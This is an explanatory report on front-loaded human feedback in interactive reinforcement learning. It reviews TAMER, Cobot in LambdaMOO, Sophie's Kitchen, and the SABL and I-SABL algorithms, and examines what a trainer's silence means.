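# Front-loaded human feedback in interactive reinforcement learning

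## How people train agents with approval and disapproval

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person teaches a computer program or a robot by watching it act and reacting to what it does, often by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Researchers call the program the agent and the person the trainer. The trainer does not need to know how to program or be able to do the task. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without matching the athlete's skill. Trainers tend to react often at the start of a session and seldom later, a habit called front-loading in this report. Front-loading matters because in many of these methods the agent has no other source of instruction, and because a trainer who has gone quiet may be satisfied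 or simply bored.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no trainer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward, which a programmer defines in advance, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A sensible policy is "on below 70, off otherwise", but the thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and has to find that rule by trial and error.

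Reward describes only the present moment. Suppose that the heater warms the room by three degrees per step and that the room loses three degrees per step without it. At 65°F the thermostat earns nothing whichever action it takes, even though switching the heater on is better. Value is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect from that point on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, switching on at 65°F brings the room to 68°F one step later. A sensible policy then keeps it between 68 and 71 and earns a point at every step, so the value is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Leaving the heater off for one step first delays the points by two steps and reduces the value to 7.29. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value the current policy achieves from the same state. If the thermostat already follows the sensible policy,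 leaving the heater off has an advantage of 7.29 − 9 = −1.71. An agent that receives only 0s and 1s needs many trials to estimate these numbers.

A programmed reward arrives at every step, on the same scale, for as long as the computer runs. A person could in principle score every action too, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this impractical in most cases because it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The person also changes during the session. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, list the trainer's knowledge and exhaustion among the conditions under which people make judgements, and neither applies to a programmed reward.

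The largest difference is that a person's silence has no fixed meaning, whereas a 0 from the thermostat's reward function always means that the room is too warm or too cold. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a trainer who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every move in the right direction and withholding reward for the rest. Her silence is criticism, but another trainer might be silent because they are content with what the robot is doing.

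### Three uses of a human judgement

The oldest approach uses the human signal in place of a programmed reward. In the early 2000s, Charles Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent that learned this way from people's reactions in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal did something similar with an agent in a simulated kitchen, but they added the human signal to a programmed reward at each step. In such a sum, the human signal is zero at any step where the person gives no feedback.

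Trainers' approval already takes future consequences into account. Someone who sees the heater come on at 65°F and presses the approval key, for example, is anticipating the warm room. An agent that then adds up expected future approval, as it would programmed rewards, counts the same good consequences twice. Designers seem to have adjusted for this without explicitly saying so. Programmed rewards rarely come with a discount factor below 0.9, but the kitchen agent used 0.75 and Cobot used 0.7. At 0.7, a reward ten steps away keeps less than 3 per cent of its weight. The central theoretical lesson of this line of work, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that human feedback is not a reward in the technical sense.

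A second approach uses each reaction as a label from which the agent learns to predict how the trainer would judge any action. TAMER, discussed below, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. A related algorithm, Advise, counts reactions instead of learning a predictive model. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the trainer marks actions "right" or "wrong", and for each pair of state and action the algorithm keeps Δ, the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" marks. It also keeps an estimate C of how often the trainer is correct. The probability that the action is right is then C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). If the trainer is correct 80 per cent of the time and an action has two more "right" marks than "wrong" ones, this probability is 94 per cent. A third method, COACH, treats approval as an estimate of an action's advantage.

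The third approach fits a reward model to people's comparisons or ratings of longer stretches of behaviour. This model predicts how people would judge behaviour, and its predictions replace the programmed reward.

### The TAMER algorithm

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009) tested it on two tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program.

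The agent first checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the previous step. The result is a number h, positive for approval, negative for disapproval and 0 for neither.

Next it has to decide which action the trainer meant. In Tetris this is easy, because placing a piece counts as one action and pieces come down at a rate of less than one per second. In Mountain Car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that a key press refers to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely, and divided the credit accordingly. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step's action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

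Then comes the learning. The agent describes each situation and action by a list of features f, such as how a placement would change the Tetris board, and predicts the trainer's signal as a weighted sum of them. Call this prediction H(s, a), where s is the state and a the action. The error is the difference between the signal and the prediction, and the algorithm shifts the weights w in proportion to it:

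w ← w + step size × (h − H(s, a)) × f

If the agent predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the weights change so that similar placements will score higher next time. When several actions share the credit, f is the credit-weighted average of their features. This is supervised learning, like fitting a curve to data points. Because the features describe situations in general terms, one reaction also changes the predictions for states the agent has never encountered.

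When h is 0, the algorithm skips the update. Knox and Stone's reason is that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because the agent is already good enough.

Finally, the agent computes H(s, a) for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It does not look ahead, since the trainer has presumably done so already. Unlike most reinforcement learners, it also does not need to try actions at random. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its prediction falls until another action's is higher, and the agent tries that one instead. But the agent may miss a good action if the trainer does not know its worth, because then nobody steers the agent towards it.

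The method is fast. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the strongest automatic methods of the time learned nothing in their first hundred games or more. After thousands of games, those methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the human-trained agents did. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent any better. TAMER does not learn when the trainer gives no feedback, so most agents' policies stayed fixed from the sixth game on.

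*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes screen images as input, and widened the window of credit to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. With 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did. Another change is that Deep TAMER stores past feedback and retrains on samples of it at regular intervals, so its predictions keep changing after the trainer stops, using only old judgements.

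### Comparisons, ratings and reward models

To learn a reward model from comparisons, the system shows a person two clips of behaviour and records which one the person prefers. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the chance of preferring the first clip to the difference between the total rewards R₁ and R₂ that the model assigns to the two:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

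If the first clip's predicted reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers that clip is 73 per cent. If it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy that earns a high predicted reward.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a person comparing two bad clips can call them equal but cannot call them bad. Their own method uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and corrects the model where the ranking departs from the ratings. It remains unsettled whether ratings or comparisons are easier for people. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports the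 common assumption that relative judgements are easier than absolute scores. Kaufmann and colleagues agree, and add that comparisons reduce bias and inconsistency. However, Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found ratings less effort than comparisons. That measured result deserves more weight than an assumption, but one study of particular tasks does not settle the question.

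TAMER and its contemporaries represent the field's origins more than its current practice. In 2025 and 2026, developers of large language models combine reward models trained on comparisons with tasks whose answers a program can check, and they use other models for much of the judging. Lambert reports, however, that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive asset. Research systems such as GUIDE still use live feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes how GUIDE's trainer gives feedback on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, and how a reward model fitted to those signals provides the feedback after the trainer leaves.

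### Volunteered and requested feedback

A TAMER trainer decides when to react, whereas in most work with reward models the system decides when to ask for feedback. It sends the person a query, such as a pair of clips, and waits for the answer while the agent keeps practising. Much research goes into choosing these queries. A common technique is to train several reward models on the same answers and ask about the clips on which their predictions differ most. But informative queries can be hard to answer. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that one popular criterion favours pairs of nearly equal quality, which people find hardest to tell apart.

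When trainers volunteer feedback, a decline in how often they give it reflects their own behaviour and may be explained by satisfaction, attention or changing standards. If the system requests the feedback instead, the decline is a design decision. Kharyal and colleagues, for example, collect ratings more often at the start of training and less often as it proceeds. A chart of judgements over time could look the same in both cases, but it would be evidence about human behaviour only if trainers had volunteered the feedback.

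The feedback rate is the share of the agent's steps in a stretch of training that receive any feedback, positive or negative. A silence is a step on which the trainer could have given feedback but didn't. If a trainer reacts to 300 of the first 500 steps and to 50 of the next 500, the feedback rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent, and the session is front-loaded. Rates from different tasks can't be compared directly because steps differ in length. A Mountain Car trainer who presses a key once a second reacts to roughly one step in seven, while a Tetris trainer at the same pace would react to every piece.

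For requested feedback, the feedback budget is the total number of human judgements available for a training run, and the feedback schedule is the rule for distributing them over the run. Feedback efficiency is how good a policy becomes per unit of human feedback. It differs from the more familiar measure of how many steps of practice an agent needs, because an agent can practise for millions of steps on a few hundred judgements. It also depends on the unit of feedback. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a rating on a ten-point scale carries up to 3.3 bits, and a fair comparison has to allow for the time each takes.

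Experiments with simulated trainers usually reduce people's feedback habits to a single setting, the probability of giving feedback at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) calls this the feedback likelihood and sets it to 0.2 in a small version of Pac-Man, so the simulated trainer reacts to about one step in five. Because the value is fixed for the whole run, the trainer gives feedback about as often in the last game as in the first.

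## What the records of human trainers show

The expectation that trainers give less feedback over time goes back at least to Cobot, an agent that learned from people's reactions in LambdaMOO. Cobot's logs show a decline, but it is hard to tell from them whether individual trainers gave less feedback or left. Some later studies found that feedback increased.

### Cobot's five months in LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO is laid out like a mansion, where users walk between rooms, talk, and act by typing verbs. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty users. At first it responded only when users addressed it. On 10 May 2000 its designers let it act on its own initiative, and every few minutes it picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, raise one of four kinds of topic, or start one of two kinds of "roll call",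 a local word game in which users join in if they agree with a phrase. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" after an action. Cobot also counted verbs such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals. It learned separate preferences for each user and combined the preferences of the users present.

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports the logs up to 10 October 2000. Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 3,171 of them (5 per cent) received a reward or punishment. The feedback came from 254 users, very unevenly. Of these users, 218 gave feedback on 20 or fewer actions, while 15 gave feedback on 50 or more. Two dedicated trainers, User M and User S, gave feedback on 594 and 69 actions respectively.

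Cobot learned the clear preferences of both User M and User S. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for her chose them with probability 0.99. The policy for User S chose social commentary with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if it had picked at random among the nine actions.

Cobot's average reward fell, although an agent that learns what people like should earn a rising average. Isbell and colleagues plotted the average both as rewards minus punishments and as the amount of feedback regardless of sign. Both measures fell for all users combined, and for User M and User S individually. The unsigned measure matters more here because a fall in net reward alone could mean that users had started punishing more.

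Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Users' tastes may drift, since LambdaMOO's users prize novelty and a feature that excites them at first may later irritate them. Or satisfied users may stop responding, because once Cobot behaves as they wish, they see no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Drifting taste easily explains a fall in net reward, but it explains the fall in total feedback less well, because irritated users could have punished Cobot instead of going quiet. Satisfaction explains both, and Isbell and colleagues consider Users M and S strong evidence for it. That seems too confident, because two people who respond less after the agent has learned their preferences may equally have tired of the game.

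### What a falling average implies

The chart shows a cumulative average, which at every point covers everything since the launch. Let A be the average after n actions and x the feedback on the next action. The new average is

A + (x − A) / (n + 1)

so the average falls whenever x is below it. This makes the curve slow to forget. Suppose that users respond to 20 per cent of the first 1,000 actions and to 5 per cent of all later ones. The cumulative average is 20 per cent after 1,000 actions, 12.5 per cent after 2,000, 6.5 per cent after 10,000 and 5.25 per cent after 60,000. The curve falls for the whole five months, although users slowed down only once. Cobot took about 400 actions a day, so in this example the slowdown happened on the third day.

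A cumulative average can fall while people are becoming more responsive. If the feedback rate is 20 per cent in the first thousand actions, 5 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third, the average still drops from 12.5 to 11 per cent over the third thousand. Cobot's chart is therefore good evidence that feedback was more frequent earlier, but not that users kept slowing down.

It is also unclear which actions the average covers. The journal version, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), states that the horizontal axis counts only actions that received feedback. That cannot be right, since the axis runs to 60,000 and only 3,171 actions received any. The heights do not fit either, because User M's rewards and punishments add up to 607.63 over 594 events, or about 1 per event, and the vertical axis stops at 0.2. The chart must include actions that received no feedback.

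User M's curve may cover actions Cobot took while she was away, since the description doesn't limit it to the times when she was in the room. If it does, the curve would fall when she visited less often, even if she was as responsive as ever during her visits.

### Trainers who leave

Departures cause a larger problem when researchers pool many trainers. For example, ten trainers might each respond to half of all steps until they quit, with one quitting after every 100 steps.

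| Steps | Trainers still present | Feedback given | Rate over the original ten | Rate over those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 10 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 101–200 | 9 | 450 | 45% | 50% |
| 401–500 | 6 | 300 | 30% | 50% |
| 901–1,000 | 1 | 50 | 5% | 50% |

The pooled feedback count falls by nine tenths, even though no trainer gives feedback less often while training. It is a mistake to count the steps after a trainer quits as silences, because a trainer who has left cannot respond.

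Dividing by the number of trainers still present solves the problem in this example only because all ten are alike. If five instead responded to 80 per cent of steps and five to 20 per cent, the average among those present would start at 50 per cent. It would drop to 20 per cent if the five more responsive trainers left first and rise to 80 per cent if the others did, again without any change in anyone's behaviour. A sound record shows each trainer's responses separately and includes when they left.

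Cobot's pooled curve is open to this objection because most of its trainers were light users. If many of these 218 people tried the new commands soon after the launch and then lost interest, their departure alone would pull the curve down. It would not affect the separate curves for Users M and S, so the evidence that individuals slowed down comes from only two of the 254 trainers, and it holds only if both kept visiting.

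A much larger study has a similar weakness. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, asked visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam to train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros for up to 15 minutes. They kept the data of 498 of the 561 participants and counted how many steps in every 200 received feedback. The number rose early in training and then fell steeply in all four versions of the experiment. But visitors could quit at any time or press the space bar to switch training off, which froze the policy and disabled feedback. If the averages count steps after quitting or with training off as zeros, part of the fall comes from people who had stopped training.

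Satisfaction with a high score is unlikely to explain the rest of the decline in feedback. When Li and colleagues tested the policies saved during training, the scores also rose quickly and then dropped. They observed that trainers first taught Mario to run to the right, which earns the most points, and later taught it behaviour such as collecting mushrooms, which earns none. Some of these trainers may have been pleased with a lower-scoring Mario, but others were still trying to teach it something new as the feedback declined.

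### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, expected feedback to decline because of Cobot, but found the opposite. They studied Sophie, a simulated robot that has to learn to bake a cake. Its kitchen holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and can be in about 10,000 states. Players could not give Sophie orders, but they could drag the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also attach the message to an object by clicking on it, although the learning algorithm did not use this information.

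Eighteen people played for as long as they felt necessary. The experimenter then tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone and paid each player between $5 and $10 depending on the result. All but one player successfully taught Sophie the task.

Players sent 0.77 messages per action on average, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session. By the third quarter, many players were close to one message per action or above it. The ratio can exceed 1 because a player can send several messages during one action. In interviews, players said that although Sophie did not react to their feedback at once, they realised at some point that it was helping and gave more from then on.

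Dividing each session into quarters avoids the drop-out problem, since every player appears in every quarter. But it may hide a decline in feedback from satisfied players, because they could end the kitchen game instead of staying on without giving feedback, as satisfied LambdaMOO users could. The published chart also leaves out the final quarter, when players would have been most likely to give less feedback.

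Messages attached to objects became less common even as total feedback rose. Many players tried them at first and then gave up, telling the interviewers that they did not seem to work, and the players were right. Fifteen of the eighteen players also sent feedback about the bowl or tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues read a positive message of this kind as a hint to pick the object up, because Sophie had not yet done anything with it that deserved praise. In a second study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the agent so that it could use such guidance, and it learned significantly better. Follow-up studies with 200 people, described in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006), found that trainers also teach differently when the agent makes its learning process more visible.

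Counting hints and judgements together complicates any measure of feedback over time. If a player sends ten hints and ten judgements in the first quarter and only ten judgements in the last, the number of messages halves even though the player judges the agent as often as before.

### More praise than criticism

On average, 69.8 per cent of the players' messages to Sophie were positive. Most players already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before the agent was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that the agent received more praise because it improved. Some players said they believed the agent would learn better from praise. Players may also have felt that criticism was useless, because an agent of this type does not visibly react to a negative message and can seem to be ignoring it.

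The size of this bias varies widely. Only 52 per cent of the museum visitors' signals were positive (107,395 positive and 99,702 negative). At the other extreme, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports that 17 per cent of participants in a Tetris study kept giving positive feedback to an agent that was playing terribly.

Researchers disagree about how the bias changes over time. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* reports that trainers in earlier TAMER tests became more positive as the robot improved. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people give less positive feedback over time, but also that they give more when they notice the agent improving. Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers measure the amount of positive feedback or its share of all feedback. If a trainer gives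 60 positive and 40 negative signals early on, and 30 positive and 10 negative later, the amount of positive feedback halves while its share rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

### How general is the decline?

The clearest counterexample to the idea that people give less feedback as an agent improves comes from a collaborative game in which a person and an agent collect matching cards. The person types instructions and can press a key to approve or disapprove while the agent carries them out. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) ran 3,368 of these games in eleven rounds and retrained the agent after each round on all the feedback so far. The share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7 to 82.1 per cent. The share of actions that received positive feedback rose from 44.9 to 60.3 per cent, while the share that received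 negative feedback fell from 10.1 to 4.7 per cent, so the combined share rose from about 55 to 65 per cent.

These trainers were paid crowdworkers, and Suhr and Artzi limited each to about eight games per agent in a round. Each round also used a new version of the agent. The figures only compare rounds, so trainers could still have given less feedback as a game went on, or from one game to the next within a round. But the figures do show that a better agent does not always receive less feedback.

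Some newer systems collect feedback in a way that hides any decline in the rate. *GUIDE* (2024) asked 50 people with no training in the task to assess agents for ten minutes. The resulting data contain two judgements per second, and every recorded clip has a value, so a bored trainer would produce careless values rather than a lower feedback rate. *Pref-GUIDE* examines these values and finds that people scored similar behaviour very differently, which it attributes to standards that shift during training. Its plots show each clip's score but not when the trainer gave it, so shifting standards and random inconsistency would look much the same.

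*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) looks at effort instead of approval. People received positive feedback on their teaching in five successive iterations, and the share who responded by teaching more fell from 54 to 29 per cent in one group and from 47 to 27 per cent in the other. Encouragement was apparently losing its effect, but total effort did not necessarily fall.

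The decline is therefore less universal than the literature often suggests. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* presents it as a general tendency, and Navidi (2020), in *Human / AI Interaction Loop Training*, designs a system on the assumption that people with limited patience stop praising correct actions. Feedback fell in LambdaMOO, in the museum and in the original TAMER study of Tetris, but rose in Sophie's Kitchen and in the card game.

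One plausible reason for the difference is that some trainers had more at stake. Sophie's players earned more if she baked well, and the card players needed a competent partner to score points, whereas LambdaMOO's users and the museum visitors were volunteers with little to lose. The museum study partly tested this explanation, because 289 of its trainers saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of family or friends in the same room. These trainers seemed to give somewhat more feedback during the first 1,000 steps, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their feedback also fell steeply afterwards.

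## Satisfied teachers fall silent

A trainer who only corrects mistakes gives less feedback as the agent improves. Isbell and colleagues suspected that Cobot's users similarly gave less feedback once they were satisfied. If so, silence late in training signals approval, and an agent that skips steps without feedback, as TAMER does, discards evidence. But other trainers use silence as criticism, and in COACH zero feedback means that an action was about as good as the agent's usual behaviour. An agent can therefore learn from silence only if it is given, or can infer, the trainer's meaning.

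### Four training strategies

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng et al., 2015) classifies trainers by when they react. A balanced trainer rewards correct actions and punishes wrong ones. A reward-focused trainer rewards correct actions and ignores wrong ones, as many dog trainers do with treats. A punishment-focused trainer punishes wrong actions and ignores correct ones, and an inactive trainer seldom reacts to either. The classification depends on whether the trainer reacts to each kind of action more than half the time.

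In their studies, people taught a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve places around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Pressing a button ended the session. Some trainers were volunteers from a university and dog-training forums, and others were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

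| Strategy | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid workers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The figures for paid workers exclude sessions in which the dog learned less than half of the task, so they may understate the number of inactive trainers. Even so, punishment-focused trainers, whose silence most clearly means "carry on", were rare in both groups.

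In the first volunteer study, people with more experience training dogs were significantly more likely to be reward-focused, which helps to explain why volunteers and paid workers differed. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24 per cent of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10 to 14 per cent without the cry, but this difference was not significant either. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such features influenced trainers, but their tests do not support this.

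The task seems to matter much more. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues asked 30 paid workers to teach a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". Each command took many steps, and the dog often took correct ones without any feedback. About four fifths of the training sessions were inactive, and 13 or 14 per cent were punishment-focused. On the easiest command, the punishment-focused share was 32 per cent. Peng and colleagues suggest that trainers ignored good behaviour because they saw so much of it.

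Workers trained 54 of the 180 tasks more than once, and in 70 per cent of these they gave fewer signals over time. When trainers changed strategy, 71 per cent of the changes were to the inactive strategy. In 90 per cent of the cases where a punishment-focused trainer became inactive, the dog had already learned the command. Peng and colleagues conclude that these trainers had stopped teaching and were checking the result.

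This is the most direct evidence that trainers go quiet because they are satisfied, but it is weaker than it looks. The dogs learned 90 per cent of all tasks, so most trainers who went quiet for any other reason would also have gone quiet after a success. Peng and colleagues had expected workers to tire of giving feedback, which could also explain the change to the inactive strategy.

### How SABL learns from silence

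In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) turned the four strategies into a learning algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL). SABL assumes that each situation has one correct action and that the trainer misjudges the agent's action with probability e. The trainer withholds reward with probability m₊ after an action they think is correct, and withholds punishment with probability m₋ after one they think is wrong.

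Silence can follow a correct action in two ways. Either the trainer judges the action correctly and withholds the reward, or misjudges it and withholds the punishment. The same reasoning applies to a wrong action, which gives

P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − e) × m₊ + e × m₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = e × m₊ + (1 − e) × m₋

If e = 0.1, m₊ = 0.8 and m₋ = 0.2, the trainer punishes most mistakes and seldom praises. The probability of silence is then 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 after a correct action and 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 after a wrong one. Silence is 2.85 times as likely after a correct action, and this ratio measures how strongly silence suggests that the action was correct. If m₊ and m₋ are both 0.1, the probability of silence is 0.10 in either case, so silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

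| Trainer (e = 0.1) | m₊ | m₋ | Silence after correct | Silence after wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.85 |
| Reward-focused | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Inactive, but slightly readier to punish | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.31 |

Even a nearly silent trainer can be informative. In the last row, each silence is weak evidence, but ten silences after the same action multiply the odds that the action is correct by almost 15.

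SABL starts by giving every action the same probability of being correct. After each step, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each action's probability by the chance that the trainer would have responded that way if the action were correct, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The next time the situation arises, the agent takes the action most likely to be correct.

If the dog runs left and the punishment-focused trainer in the table stays silent, the probability that left is correct rises from 25 to 49 per cent. A second silence raises it to 73 per cent, almost as high as the 75 per cent that a single reward would have produced. A reward multiplies the odds by (1 − e) / e, which is 9 here, whatever the trainer's strategy; only the effect of silence depends on m₊ and m₋. When the two are equal, silence has no effect, and SABL weighs "right" and "wrong" marks much like Advise, the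 counting algorithm that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping*.

In the model, feedback can also become front-loaded without any change in the trainer. An agent that picks at random among four actions is correct a quarter of the time, and the punishment-focused trainer gives feedback on 62 per cent of the agent's steps. Once the agent is correct 95 per cent of the time, the same trainer gives feedback on only 28 per cent. The reward-focused trainer's feedback rate rises from 38 to 72 per cent. This may be why feedback increased in the card-matching game, whose players gave far more praise than criticism.

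### Inferring the trainer's strategy

SABL needs to know m₊ and m₋ in advance. Its extension, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), estimates them from the session so far. If the agent has learned from rewards that the dog should run left when a rat comes from the left, it can compare how often the trainer was silent after the dog ran left and after it ran elsewhere. If silence mostly followed the mistakes, it is probably criticism, and the agent can interpret silence that way in situations where it has not yet learned the correct action.

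I-SABL does this by expectation–maximisation, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. It starts from a random policy and treats it as correct. It then weights every combination of m₊ and m₋ between 0 and 1 by how well that combination explains the whole history of feedback. With these weights, it gives each action a in each situation a score and picks the highest:

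score(a) = α × (rewards for a − punishments for a) + β × (silences after a)

The new policy replaces the old one, and the process repeats until the policy stops changing. For a known strategy, α is ln((1 − e) / e) and β is the logarithm of the ratio in the table. The punishment-focused trainer gives α = 2.20 and β = 1.05. For a reward-focused trainer β is negative, so silences count against an action. When the strategy is unknown, β averages over the weighted combinations. (One line of the published derivation has m₊ where m₋ belongs, but the term drops out before the final formula.)

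I-SABL needs some explicit feedback first, because it can infer almost nothing about the strategy of a trainer who is silent from the start. Heavy early feedback therefore also shows the agent what later silence means, provided the trainer's strategy stays the same.

### Tests with people and simulated trainers

The first volunteer study had 126 participants, of whom 71 finished training at least one dog. It compared SABL with two algorithms that treat feedback as numbers and average it. One skips silent steps, like TAMER, and the other counts them as zero, like Cobot. The dog learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions with SABL, against 17 and 19 per cent with the other two. But this version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer, so it also ignored silence. Its success supports treating feedback as evidence about which action is correct, but doesn't show whether learning from silence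 helps.

The second study tested that directly with 43 participants, 26 of whom finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions with I-SABL and 23 per cent with SABL, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps. However, most of these participants had experience with dogs, and 62 of the 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, in which silence meant "wrong". The study shows that an agent can learn from people's silence, but not that the silence means "carry on".

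Neither study reports how much feedback people saved, because Loftin and colleagues counted the agent's actions, not the trainer's key presses. The available figures come from simulated trainers that taught an agent one of 192 possible tasks on a grid. With a punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL identified the task after 14.8 signals on average, 60 per cent fewer than the 37.4 SABL needed when it assumed a balanced trainer. With a reward-focused trainer the saving was 24 per cent, though the margins of error overlap, and with a balanced trainer it was negligible. SABL failed in most runs when it assumed a punishment-focused trainer but had a reward-focused one, or the reverse. The simulated trainers followed the model exactly and never changed strategy, so the figures are closer to a best case than to what people would achieve.

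*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports a separate experiment on whether silence means approval. In it, 26 volunteers judged recorded games of Pac-Man and were silent 30 per cent of the time. A learning agent did better when it treated these silences as approval. The experimenters then told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Even with these volunteers' data, treating silence as approval worked better than treating it as criticism.

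Part of this advantage came from the recorded play rather than the volunteers' judgements. When Cederborg and colleagues ignored those judgements and labelled every recorded action "good", the agent also did better than when they labelled every action "bad". The recorded play was better than random, so approving all of it was already useful.

### Trainers who change strategy

I-SABL fits a single strategy to the whole session. A trainer might start out balanced, with m₊ and m₋ both at 0.1, and move to 0.8 and 0.2 once the dog behaves well. An agent that assumes the balanced strategy throughout misses the evidence in the later silences. If it assumes 0.8 and 0.2 throughout, then each time the trainer doesn't react to an early mistake, the agent multiplies the odds that the action was correct by 2.85, although silence carries no information at that stage.

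The damage is worse if the meaning of silence reverses. Suppose the reward-focused trainer in the table has taught the dog to run left, and the dog is 95 per cent certain that left is correct. The trainer, now satisfied, stops praising and only punishes mistakes. Three silences should raise the dog's certainty to 99.8 per cent. If the dog still takes silence as criticism, they lower it to 45 per cent, and after a fourth silence the dog stops running left.

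Some real trainers describe changes like this. One participant in Loftin and colleagues' study tolerated mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had learned. Another always ignored mistakes, and rewarded every correct action at first but only a random selection later. Loftin and colleagues say that in both cases silence went from negative to neutral or positive. That is doubtful for the second trainer, because silence was still more likely after a mistake than after a correct action. It was therefore still negative feedback, though weaker.

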